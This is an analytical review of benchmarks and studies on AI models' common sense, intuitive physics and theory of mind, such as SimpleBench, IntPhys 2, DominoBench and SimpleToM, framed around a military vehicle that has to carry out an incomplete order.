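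The study came out in January 2026, but its models date from 2025 or earlier, so it can't show that the leading models of late 2026 have the same weakness. Two of its strongest models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini, already averaged above 70 per cent on the newer problems with only weak swings, although their training data is secret. Their successors are unlikely to do worse on these puzzles, but success now wouldn't prove much because the puzzles have been public for so long. A proper repeat would need new ones. The study also acknowledges that its problems are not very diverse. More recent evidence that small edits can mislead models comes from CORE-100's paired questions, on which GPT-5.4 was clearly less selective than people in July 2026.

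### SimpleBench

Newer benchmarks are meant to stay difficult as models improve, so they use questions that were hard for models when the developers wrote the test. SimpleBench has 213 questions about space, time, social situations and verbal tricks, with six options each. In one of its public examples, someone drops ice cubes into a frying pan while frying an egg. The question gives figures for how many cubes go in each minute and asks how many whole cubes are left at the end of the third minute. The answer is none because ice melts in a hot pan, although the figures make the question look like arithmetic.

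*Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports that nine people averaged 83.7 per cent on SimpleBench. At the benchmark's launch in 2024, the best of 13 models, o1-preview, scored 41.7 per cent. GPT-4o scored 17.8 per cent, about what guessing would give, and GPT-4o mini scored 10.7 per cent, which suggests the tempting wrong answers misled it. Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4 per cent by November 2025, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 80 per cent in early 2026.

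The title of that page is therefore nearly out of date, and stronger models released since may already have passed the human figure. The remaining gap was never measured precisely. With 213 questions, a score near 80 per cent has a margin of error of about five points either way from the choice of questions alone. The human baseline is even less certain, because only nine people were tested and, as Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* notes, they answered only some of the questions.

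The standard prompt for SimpleBench also describes the model as an expert at reasoning who always picks "the most realistic answer". This hints that realism matters more than arithmetic. A sergeant who says "before dark" gives no such hint. The score therefore measures how well a model does when the prompt has hinted at a catch, which is easier than noticing one in the middle of another task.

### Whether common sense has an answer key

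All these tests assume that each question has one right answer that any sensible person would give. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) challenges this assumption. It cites Davis's description of common sense as what a "typical seven-year-old child" knows, and objects that the child he has in mind is English-speaking and middle-class. On this view, WinoGrande's large scale makes the problem worse, because the answer key then depends on which online workers wrote the questions and what they took for granted.

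The objection is much stronger for questions about social customs than for questions about physical facts. Whether a trailer fits in a shed doesn't depend on culture, but whether a driver should wave at an old man by the road or stop and greet him varies a good deal from place to place.

Whiting and Watts measured how far people agree, in a 2024 paper. They collected 4,407 statements and had 2,046 Americans rate 50 each, so that about 23 people judged every statement. The raters answered two questions: whether they agreed with the statement, and whether they thought most other people would. Let d be the share who agreed, and a the share who correctly predicted what the majority thought. Consensus is how far opinion is from an even split:

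c = 2 × |d − 0.5|

The statement's score, which they call its commonsensicality, combines the two:

m = √(c × a)

Nineteen of 22 people agreed with the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country", so d = 0.86 and the consensus is c = 0.73. Twenty-one expected others to agree, so a = 0.95 and m = 0.83. Only 12 of 21 people agreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up", so its consensus is c = 0.14. The median statement scored 0.70.

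People disagree about a lot of what is considered common sense. When researchers randomly split the raters into two halves and scored every statement separately in each, the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.60. Some of this disagreement is sampling noise, because each half had half as many raters per statement. Agreement was higher for facts than for opinions, and higher for statements about the physical world than about social life.

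Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, scored 35 models as they would people, by how often each agreed with the majority and how often it predicted the majority's view. Twenty-five scored below the median person. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5 per cent of the people. Claude 3 Opus scored higher than only about a third of them, while Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model from 2022, did about as well as GPT-4. Within model families, models with ten times as many parameters scored 8.6 points higher on average.

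They also treated each model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would agree, and compared the resulting statement scores with the human ones. The best models reached a correlation of 0.43 and GPT-4o reached 0.13, compared with 0.60 between halves of the human sample. Many of the models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 even where people were divided.

These results are weaker evidence against models than they look. The only model from 2025 was GPT-5, and all the models had to answer "yes" or "no" before giving any reasons. More importantly, 31 per cent of the statements were aphorisms or came from American campaign emails. The statements include "A ball is round", but also "Abolish the police is an extreme stance taken by democrats". Disagreeing with the majority about the second does not show that a model lacks common sense. Almost all the models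 scored much higher when Nguyen and colleagues counted only facts or statements about the physical world.

For following an order, the second question matters more than the first. The vehicle doesn't have to match the sergeant's opinions, but it has to predict what he assumes everyone knows. The relevant majority is also different, since 2,046 workers on an American website can't show what soldiers in a supply company take for granted. An army could use the same method by having a few hundred soldiers rate statements such as "A driver who finds the position empty should wait there" and scoring a model against their answers. Where the soldiers split evenly, the commander would know to write the point into the order.

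### What a high score rules out

If a model scores well on new questions that it cannot answer from the options alone, it probably has a good deal of background knowledge. Progress on SimpleBench is fair evidence of such knowledge, and it counts against the claim that training on text leaves a model with no common sense at all. It is much weaker evidence against Denning and Arquilla's more specific claim that machines cannot detect a change of context while they are working, because a benchmark question comes with its context written down and an instruction to answer it.

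The average is also a poor guide to performance on a long task. Suppose a model makes the right commonsense judgement 95 per cent of the time, roughly the human score on HellaSwag, and the water run requires 20 such judgements. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Many errors would be harmless, and a driver who makes one often notices and corrects it. None of these tests measures whether a model would do the same, because each question ends once the model answers.

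## Physical understanding learned from text, images and video

People rarely write down physical facts that everyone knows, such as that a man who walks behind a parked lorry is still there. This omission, called reporting bias, is the main reason to doubt that text alone can teach a model how the physical world behaves. Video might fill the gap, because people and objects pass behind one another in almost any street scene, and tracking them helps a model predict the next frames. So far, video models have done well in simple scenes and close to chance in complicated ones. Chat models that accept images can often do the physics when someone sets out the calculation, but otherwise they often get the outcome of a particular scene wrong.

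### The violation-of-expectation test

Infants can't say what they understand, so psychologists use violation-of-expectation experiments. They show an infant a possible event and an impossible one and measure how long the infant looks at each. Longer looking suggests that the event was unexpected. AI researchers have adapted the method for models that predict video. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains that they assume a model that has learned real physics will get lower surprise scores on possible clips than on impossible ones.

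Surprise here means prediction error. The researcher cuts a clip into overlapping windows, typically of 16 to 32 frames, and gives the model the first part of each. The model predicts the rest, and the researcher measures how far the prediction is from what the clip contains. Combining these errors gives a surprise score S for the whole clip. The model gets a pair of clips right if

S(impossible clip) > S(possible clip)

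so guessing scores 50 per cent. With a chat model, the researcher can simply ask whether the events in a clip are plausible.

The two clips have to match in everything except the violation, because some scenes are harder to predict than others. Leaves blowing in the wind could produce more prediction error than a ball that vanishes in front of a white wall. Even with matched clips, something other than the violation may cause the extra error. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out that most tests add up the error over large areas or long stretches of a clip, which makes it hard to tell whether the violation caused it.

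### IntPhys 2

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, made 1,416 clips of about ten seconds each with software for building video games. The clips test four principles:

- permanence: objects continue to exist when they are out of sight
- immutability: objects keep their shape and structure
- continuity: objects move smoothly, without jumping from place to place
- solidity: objects can't pass through one another

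Each scene consists of four clips. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick on it, and either changes course or rolls straight on. Changing course is possible only with the brick, and rolling straight on only without it. If a change of course is always harder for a model to predict, the model will get the pair without the brick right and the pair with the brick wrong, and score 50 per cent. CORE-100's paired questions similarly expose a model that always answers "drive".

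Three people rated each clip, and their majority verdict was right 96.4 per cent of the time, or 92.4 per cent on a held-out set whose answers Bordes and colleagues keep secret. A majority of three is more accurate than its members. If each person is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, so a majority score of 96.4 per cent corresponds to about 89 per cent for one person, which is still far above every model's score. The table gives percentages of correct answers, and the IntPhys column is for the original test, which used simpler scenes.

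| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 | IntPhys 2, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos 4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | not given | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| People (majority of three) | not given | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The main IntPhys 2 scores overstate the models' performance, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. The predictive models also did slightly worse when they judged one clip at a time, as the people did, than when they compared two clips.

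### Why V-JEPA passed the first test and not the second

V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, learns by predicting hidden parts of a video. It predicts the list of numbers that another part of the network would compute from the hidden part, rather than the pixels themselves, so it can ignore details such as the exact position of every leaf. Its score of 98.3 per cent on the original IntPhys is good evidence that a model can learn something like object permanence from unlabelled video. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports a similar result for a model of the same general type, whose prediction error rose when objects in simple simulated settings suddenly jumped to a random place.

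IntPhys 2 has more realistic and varied scenes than its predecessor, the camera sometimes moves, and objects stay hidden for longer. Bordes and colleagues think the greater demand on short-term memory is a notable reason for the drop. A model that handles 16 frames at a time can cover a longer period only if the frames are further apart. At ten frames per second, the window covers 1.6 seconds, so once a ball has been behind a wall for three seconds, the model's input contains no sign of it. At three frames per second, the window covers more than five seconds, but a ball rolling at one metre per second moves 33 centimetres between frames.

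If memory is the cause, V-JEPA might have learned that hidden objects persist but be unable to track a particular one for long enough. Bordes and colleagues didn't test this separately. They found that the models were also near chance when the camera stayed still, so camera movement can't be the whole explanation. Varying only how long the object is hidden in the same scenes could test the memory explanation.

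Most scores published since then come from probes like those in the Othello experiment. These probes learn from labelled clips of possible and impossible events, so they can find information that the model's prediction error doesn't reflect. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that probes on video generators and other video models were right about 55 to 68 per cent of the time on IntPhys 2. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026), a probe on a version of V-JEPA 2 reached about 58 per cent.

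*GEOPHYS* (2026) reports a much higher figure, 93.3 per cent, for a combination of several models that had to pick the impossible clip from each pair. This figure isn't comparable with the human score, because people judged clips one at a time. The result suggests that different models detect different violations, and each model was best at a different one of the four principles.

More natural footage doesn't seem to be enough either. According to *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Su and colleagues (2025) trained a model on SAYCam, video from cameras worn by young children, and reported limited performance on IntPhys 2. None of these follow-ups tests a chat model from 2026, so they don't show how well current chat models would recognize an impossible event.

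### Not seeing, not knowing and not applying

A low score on any of these tests has at least three possible causes. Suppose the water vehicle drives into a flooded ford and the current sweeps it away. Its model may have misperceived the scene by misreading the depth on the marker post. It may never have learned that fast water can push a heavy vehicle sideways. Or it may have read the depth correctly and learned this effect of currents, but planned the route without using either fact. More training on floods would help with the second cause but might do little for the other two.

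In *Pixels to Principles*, Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025) tried to find out where the failure occurs. They tested nine open chat models, with up to 78 billion parameters, on GRASP, which uses simulated clips of balls that fall, roll, collide or disappear behind things. No model averaged more than 54 per cent correct, compared with about 80 per cent for people. Yet the largest Qwen 2.5 VL model got 99.7 per cent on basic questions about colour, shape and movement in similar clips, so it could recognise what the clips showed.

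Chat models of this kind have a vision part, which turns the frames into lists of numbers, and a language part, which writes the answer. Ballout and colleagues trained probes on both. A probe on the vision part of the largest InternVL 2.5 model could tell possible clips from impossible ones 85.0 per cent of the time. In all nine models, probes on the vision part did better than probes on the language part, even when the prompt stated what would count as a violation. Ballout and colleagues conclude that the vision part captures the relevant information but the language part does not use it.

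That conclusion may be too strong. The 4,096 clips come from only 16 scenes, and the probes were trained and tested on different clips from the same scenes. A probe could therefore learn that the ball should end up on the floor in one particular scene, even if the vision part represents nothing as general as gravity. On IntPhys 2, the probes were at chance for both parts. Neither part may have had the information, or it may have been lost when Ballout and colleagues averaged the activity over all frames before training the probes. Averaging can obscure a brief event, such as a ball changing shape behind a wall.

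### Predicting and explaining particular scenes

*PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on three topics from school mechanics: centre of mass, levers and Newton's first law. The questions use simulations and real tabletop recordings. For levers, a model has to compare weight times distance from the pivot on each side. For instance, three kilograms at 20 centimetres balances two kilograms at 30 centimetres.

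Accuracy ranged from 25 per cent, about what guessing would give, to 85 per cent, and no model led on all three topics. GPT-5 was best on centre of mass, with 70 per cent, and on levers, where its score appears as 70 per cent in one place in the paper and 76 in another. OpenAI's o4-mini was best on Newton's first law, with 85 per cent against GPT-5's 77.5. Mak and colleagues take this as a sign of specialized rather than general understanding, but o4-mini's lead is small. The published percentages would fit about 40 questions per topic, which would make that lead three questions.

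Both of those models date from 2025. Three tests from late 2026 include much newer models and do more to separate the causes of failure.

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) gives a model a drawing of people, ramps, ledges, pendulums, seesaws and dominoes. Someone pushes a ball, which starts a chain reaction, and the model has to predict which people the moving objects will hit. The 854 drawings come in 427 pairs that differ in one measurement, such as the width of a counterweight, and that difference determines whether one particular person is hit. The correct answers come from a physics simulator. The table shows how often, in percent, models were right about that person and how often they were right about everyone in both drawings of a pair.

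| | Deciding person, no help | Deciding person, with calculation | Both drawings, no help | Both drawings, with calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 75 | 81 | 40 | 42 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 75 | 80 | 39 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61 | 85 | 16 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 59 | 88 | 13 | 49 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 53 | 78 | 5 | 22 |

Without help, most of these models scored only slightly above the 50 per cent that a model would get on the deciding person by always giving the same answer for both drawings. Four Claude models gave the same answer for both drawings in 50 to 69 per cent of pairs. They were also overconfident. In most cases they put the chance that the deciding person would die at 80 per cent or more, or 20 per cent or less, and these confident predictions were right only 59 to 63 per cent of the time.

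To test whether the models had misread the drawings, Ferrara replaced the drawings with text that gave the exact position of every object. Three Claude models were right about the deciding person 60 to 64 per cent of the time with the text, up from 57 to 59 per cent with the drawings, so misreading the drawings explains few of their errors. Telling Claude Opus 5.5 which step in the chain to think about raised its accuracy from 59 to 65 per cent on the same smaller set. Giving it the deciding calculation without the result raised its accuracy to 91 per cent.

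The last hint supplies both the calculation and numbers that no still picture can show, such as the speed of the ball when it reaches a ledge. The results with this hint therefore don't establish that the models have learned the physics but fail to apply it. A model might have learned which formula to use but estimated the speed badly. Giving the formula and the numbers in separate hints would show which of them the model lacked.

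The GPT-6 models gained much less from the calculation than the other models did. They may already have been working out some of the quantities themselves, but that doesn't explain why they did worse with the calculation than the older GPT-5.6-Sol.

Ferrara didn't measure how well people do. Many people might also do badly, since the pairs sit close to a tipping point. A driver can have common sense without being able to tell whether a counterweight is a quarter of a square too narrow. DominoBench is better evidence about careful physical prediction than about the background knowledge that a sergeant takes for granted. Such prediction would matter for the ford, where a few centimetres of water can decide whether the vehicle gets across.

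*CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the task. A model is given pictures from inside a simulated device and has to work out what someone outside did to it. One of the 20 devices is a vehicle cabin in which balloons, balls and pendulums move. When a car speeds up, for example, a helium balloon drifts forwards and a hanging weight swings back. There are six steps, effects from earlier steps can linger, and an answer counts only if the model identifies every control at every step.

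GPT-6.1 Sol did best, with 68.0 per cent, and reached 74.0 per cent when allowed to reason for longer. The best open model got 12.5 per cent. On single-step questions, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 83.7 per cent. If its errors on each step were independent, it would get all six steps right about 34 per cent of the time (0.837⁶). Its actual score was twice that, so its errors must cluster in certain episodes. The model seems to understand some devices well and others poorly.

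Every question comes with a description of how the device works, which removes much of the need to know the physics beforehand. Lin and colleagues examined the models' explanations and found four kinds of error:

- missing a visible change or assigning it to the wrong part
- seeing the change but inferring the wrong cause
- failing to reconcile the pictures with one another, for instance by taking a lingering effect for a new action
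- leaving out of the final answer a control that the explanation had correctly identified

The first is a failure to see. The last is the clearest case of failing to apply knowledge, because the model had already written down the right cause. The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart, as an example from a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, shows. It correctly stated that sliding an insulating plate into an electrical device makes two metal leaves move closer together. It then applied this rule to a position that the picture didn't show, taking partly open leaves as a sign that the plate was all the way in.

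*PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used real and AI-generated videos to score models separately on seeing, reasoning and judging how realistic a video is. GPT-6 Sol had the highest average score for seeing (68.6 per cent), and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest for reasoning (67.9 per cent). No model scored more than 59 per cent when asked which of two videos was more plausible, or whether they were equally plausible.

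The averages combine tasks with very different scores. Claude Opus 5.5 put shuffled frames in the right order 91 per cent of the time but correctly predicted what would happen next only 59 per cent of the time. On questions about how an event would have gone under different conditions, such as on cobbles instead of ice, it scored 50 per cent, the highest score of any model. Ordering frames requires much less knowledge of physics, since it is often enough to know that a glass is whole before it is broken.

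Peng and colleagues also tested whether models could tell if a video contained enough information to determine, for example, how slippery a surface was. GPT-5.2 got 76 per cent of these questions right, but the newer GPT-6 Sol got only 60 per cent. A vehicle that can't judge the grip of a muddy slope from a camera image needs to recognize that it can't, so that it can test the slope slowly or ask.

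Scoring seeing and reasoning separately does not directly show why a model failed, because each stage has its own questions. A model that reasons badly about a video may also have misread it. Only a test that covers both stages in the same scene can rule that out, as DominoBench does by replacing the picture with text. The main results of CaveBench and PhysVista also don't include a human score, so it is unclear how far the best models are from ordinary competence.

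### Learning by stacking blocks

Children knock things over as well as watch them, and many psychologists think this is how they come to understand balance and weight. A similar objection to trained models, drawn from Dreyfus, is that they have never acted in the world. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this idea in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*

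They used Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small open model that accepts images, and pictures of towers of two to four simulated blocks. They trained separate copies of the model on four tasks:

- judging whether a tower with an off-centre top block is stable
- moving that top block sideways to the best position
- moving a block that lies beside the tower sideways to the centre
- moving the block beside the tower both sideways and up, on to the top

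For each task, one copy learned by trial and error. It proposed 16 answers per picture and received a reward for each. In the tasks with sideways movement only, the reward depended on the distance d between the block's final position and the best one:

- stable tower: 20 × exp(−d²)
- unstable tower: 2 × exp(−d²) − 2

A perfect placement earned 20 points. Placing a block one unit off earned about 7.4 points if the tower stood and lost about 1.3 if it didn't. One copy of the model learned by trial and error, and another learned from examples of correct answers without trying anything itself. If acting matters, the first copy should do better on new tasks.

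Both methods worked very well on the task the model had trained on. After 10,000 steps, the trial-and-error copies judged stability correctly 94 per cent of the time and earned almost the full 20 points for moving a block sideways. The copies trained on examples did as well or slightly better.

Very little of this carried over to other tasks. A copy that could place the top block almost perfectly scored about zero when it had to move the block beside the tower, although the only real difference was that the block had further to go. This happened with both kinds of training. The copy that had learned to move the top block was somewhat better than chance at judging stability, but the paper reports its accuracy inconsistently, as 62 per cent in the text and 79 per cent in the table. On 100 photographs of real wooden towers, the copies trained to judge stability were correct about 60 per cent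 of the time, below the human average.

The copy that had learned by trial and error to move a block both sideways and up averaged only 5.4 points on the purely sideways task, which should have been easy for it. This failure had little to do with physics. The score was low partly because the copy kept giving two numbers where the task asked for one, and its valid answers alone averaged 12.8.

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained probes on the models' internal activity to test whether it contained the relevant information. The probes could recover both the tower's stability and the position of the top block, even from the original model before any of this training. The researchers take this to mean that the model had the competence but didn't turn it into good performance, which would fit the third cause, not applying what it knows. However, they acknowledge that a few pixels along the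 middle of the picture are enough to tell whether a tower is stable. The probe may have picked up only information about those pixels, in which case the model encoded the block but might never have represented the tower as stable or unstable.

An additional experiment with an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gives better evidence that learning carried over from one task to the other. After learning to move the top block, the model needed fewer examples to learn to judge stability than the untrained model did. It had apparently learned something useful for both tasks, even though it could not apply it to judging stability straight away.

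The experiment counts against the idea that a little practice is enough to turn a model's knowledge into general physical skill, but it is a weak test of the larger claim about acting in the world. The model made one move per picture and never saw the tower fall, whereas a child who plays with blocks for an afternoon sees and feels the result of every push, and handles other things besides blocks. In another version, the model saw pictures of the results of two earlier moves before choosing its own. It learned that task too, but could not then do the single-picture version. The training also adjusted only a small set of added parameters in models of at most 32 billion parameters.

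## Inferring what people mean, want and take for granted

A vehicle that could predict exactly how water surges in a half-full tank might still run over the man mending a fence on the north road. If he has his back to the vehicle, he doesn't know it is about to reverse, so he won't step aside. Psychologists call the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want "theory of mind". The leading models now do well on the classic tests of this ability, but they are less reliable at using what a person knows to predict or judge what that person does.

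### The false-belief test

The best-known test checks whether someone can keep track of another person's belief that they know is false. In a typical item, Ana leaves a torch in the cab of a lorry and goes to lunch. While she is away, Ben moves it to the toolbox. The question is where Ana will look when she comes back, and the right answer is the cab, because she didn't see Ben move the torch. In a matching version she watches him move it, so the right answer is the toolbox. A model that always names the torch's real location gets only the second version right.

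Adults are good at this but not perfect. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses 12 stories of this kind, cites a human score of 83 per cent on the false-belief versions.

Early successes by language models turned out to be fragile. In another classic item, someone finds a bag labeled "chocolate" with popcorn inside, and the right answer is that they expect chocolate. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that GPT-3.5 could pass the original and still fail to recognize that a person who can see the popcorn has no false belief. The same work suggests that models find this hard because they learn only from language and have never seen a transparent bag. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, since people often write about looking through windows and glass jars. GPT-3.5 may have given the answer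 that fit the familiar version of the story, much as later models based their answer to the car wash question on the short distance.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) found that reasoning models were consistently more robust to such changes and to different wordings. It used new alterations based on Ullman's principles, because newer models may have seen his published ones in training. The researchers think that reasoning models find the right answer more reliably, and doubt that they have acquired a new kind of social reasoning. They cite earlier work in which similar training mostly helped models find answers that the original model could already reach some of the time. This fits the intermediate view and suggests that training can make a model apply what it knows more reliably.

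A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested models for the curse of knowledge, a bias in which people who know where an object is tend to overestimate how likely someone else is to look there. It used a finer measure, asking models for probabilities and comparing them with people's answers in a 2007 experiment by Birch and Bloom. GPT-5 was nearly perfect and didn't show the bias. GPT-4o-mini gave the correct container a probability of only 12 to 35 per cent and spread the rest over the others, as if the question were where the object could be. The original experiment is well known, so GPT-5's training data may have included descriptions of it.

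To fill the gaps in the water order, a driver has to work out what the sergeant believes the driver already knows. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tests models on such higher-order beliefs with 1,800 questions. In September 2026, with ordinary step-by-step prompting, GPT-6 Sol scored 59.4 per cent, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 45.6. A different method, HopTrace, raised all three to between 70 and 73 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained nearly 27 points, which suggests that it had more of the ability than its first score showed, unless the method does part of the tracking for the model. Extended thinking was switched off in the main runs, so these models may do better in normal use.

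### Using a belief to predict or judge an action

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested separately whether models can say what a person knows and whether they can use it. Their benchmark has 1,147 two-sentence stories set in places such as shops, hospitals and offices. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions:

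- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No)
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay)
- Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? (Yes)

The stories avoid words such as "see" and "notice", so answering correctly requires knowing that nobody can look inside a sealed can. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 21 models. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

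| | Awareness | Action | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Three of these models did worse than random guessing on the judgement question. They usually blamed Mary for buying mouldy crisps, even though they had said she didn't know about the mould. People who answered the same three questions for a sample of 50 stories did well on all of them, with a much smaller drop. Their scores are probably somewhat inflated, because Gu and colleagues kept only the stories that three other people all judged valid, about a third of the 3,600 they generated. GPT-5, the newest model in the study, dates from August 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

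The high awareness scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the person in every story doesn't know the key fact, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100 per cent. The false-belief test avoids this with its matching version. A similar version here could have the crisps in a clear tub, with the mould on top, to check whether the model changed its answer. This flaw doesn't explain the low scores on the other two questions, because the right answer there also always assumes that the person doesn't know, and the models often chose the other one.

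### Failing to infer a limit, or inferring it and ignoring it

A model may wrongly expect the man at the fence to step aside because its reasoning leaves out what he knows, or because it infers that he can't see the vehicle but gives this no weight. Gu and colleagues found both errors in the models' written reasoning. In one story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that he would keep his distance and call animal control, and its reasoning didn't address whether he could know about the snake. In another story, a Claude model's reasoning did address what the person knew, but the model judged the action unreasonable "regardless of the awareness of the specific issue".

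An experiment with three models gives a rough idea of how common each kind of error is. Gu and colleagues put the awareness question and the model's own answer into the prompt, then asked the other two questions. Errors that disappear with this reminder probably came from not considering what the person knew. The model made the remaining errors despite the reminder. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

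| | Action, no reminder | Action, reminder | Judgement, no reminder | Judgement, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.0 | 3.1 | 75.1 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | 50.5 | 17.2 | 84.7 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 41.8 | 10.5 | 90.0 | 74.2 |

The reminder removed most of the errors about actions in all three models. It also removed about four fifths of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgement errors, but less than a fifth of Llama's. Claude therefore seems to have mostly overlooked what the person didn't know when it judged them, whereas Llama seems to have mostly disregarded it even when reminded. The remaining errors may also have occurred because a model took "Was that reasonable?" to mean "Was that a good outcome?", to which the answer is no, because the person paid for mouldy crisps.

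The reminder is better evidence of unused knowledge than the clauses Li and colleagues added to CORE-100, because it repeats something the model had already said. SaliTrap's finding that models can recognize a trap and still comply is the same kind of evidence.

Telling the models to think carefully about what each person is aware of raised their judgement scores to between 78 and 87 per cent. Adding the reminder raised them above 90. Gu and colleagues take the need for such specific help as a sign of fragility. Part of the improvement may also be an artefact, because an instruction that made a model treat everybody as ignorant would raise the scores just as much.

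An army has to know which kind of error a model makes, because different kinds call for different remedies. If the model driving a vehicle never infers that it should let an ambulance past, adding the rule to its instructions may be enough. If it infers the rule but gives more weight to arriving before dark, repeating the rule may change little, and engineers might have to build a limit that the model cannot override. The model's written reasoning can help distinguish the two errors, but de Haan and colleagues note that reasoning models don't always write down the reasoning behind their answers.

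### Working with partners who know different things

In all these tests the model is a spectator who answers questions about a story. Two benchmarks from 2026 make it a participant.

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had pairs of models play a game in which both players must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each player has a profession. One word fits the first player's profession, one fits the second's, one fits both more loosely, and one is a common word unrelated to either. For a medic and a mechanic, the list might be "bandage", "spanner", "gloves" and "house". The best choice depends on who knows what, and both players receive this information:

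- If each knows the other's profession, both should pick "gloves".
- If the medic knows that the partner is a mechanic, but the mechanic knows nothing about the medic, both should pick "spanner".
- If neither knows the other's profession, both should pick "house".

Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in one game out of 16, or about 6 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in nearly all games of the first two kinds. When one player knew more than the other, most of the other 13 models succeeded in only 20 to 30 per cent of games, usually because the better-informed player failed to account for what its partner didn't know. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble unless the prompt told it to consider what its partner knew.

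The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest is less striking than it sounds, because most of the others were much smaller open models, with at most 31 billion parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have helped it spot the intended associations. And it isn't obvious that two people would both settle on "house".

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) put teams of agents in a simulated house. Each agent knows things the others don't, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. In one task, only one agent knew which table the team needed. It first wrote to a partner it couldn't reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to the one it could. The researchers included only tasks that agents could solve when everyone knew everything, to make sure that failures came from handling knowledge badly and not from clumsy navigation.

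The agents also answered questions about what their partners knew. On the harder of two sets of tasks, the seven models answered 45 per cent of these questions correctly on average, but none completed any task in all three attempts. Gemini Pro answered 63.3 per cent of the questions correctly and completed the task in 6.7 per cent of attempts. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often state what a partner knows but can't reliably use it.

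The results on the standard set don't fit this conclusion well. Gemini Pro completed the task in 39.2 per cent of attempts there but answered only 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly, while GPT-5.4 scored 17.5 per cent on both. The hard set exaggerates the gap because the software that generated it worked mainly from tasks that models had failed to complete. The score of zero for three successes in a row is also weak evidence, since a model that succeeds in 6.7 per cent of attempts would rarely succeed three times running. The sample also seems small, since the percentages fit about 40 tasks per set, although the paper reports 150.

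The researchers' review of 40 failures is more useful for anyone planning to put a model in a team. In 37 of them, the problem was coordination. Agents did not share a fact before a partner acted on a wrong guess, or they did what was needed but never told the partner who was waiting to hear. For example, if one vehicle found the bridge down and took another track without reporting it, the next vehicle could drive up to the same bridge.

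### The Army Research Laboratory's scale of intent

None of these tests gives a model an incomplete order to carry out. Holder (2017), working at the US Army Research Laboratory, drew up a scale for such orders in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*. The scale ranks seven types of behaviour mainly by how much interpretation and implicit knowledge they require.

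| Type | Example | What the robot must already know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic command | Go to a waypoint and watch | The route and the map |
| 2. Ambiguous reference | Go behind the parked car | Which car, and behind from whose point of view |
| 3. Performance condition | Go there undetected | How terrain and lines of sight affect who can see it |
| 4. Determining the task | Search an area's buildings for threats | What counts as a threat there, and where to look |
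| 5. Adapting the task | Break off to recover a casualty | Which tasks take priority, and the desired end state |
| 6. Several people | Take input from a whole team and support it | Who does what, and whose word counts most |
| 7. No regular human input | Choose tasks that serve the end state | The risks and rewards of each possible task |

Holder argues that only orders of type 4 or higher test whether a robot understands intent. In lower types, the human has already said what to do and the robot only has to work out how. The water order mixes several types. Identifying "the water" as the trailer behind the cookhouse is type 2, and deciding whether to turn back when the vehicle is running late is type 5.

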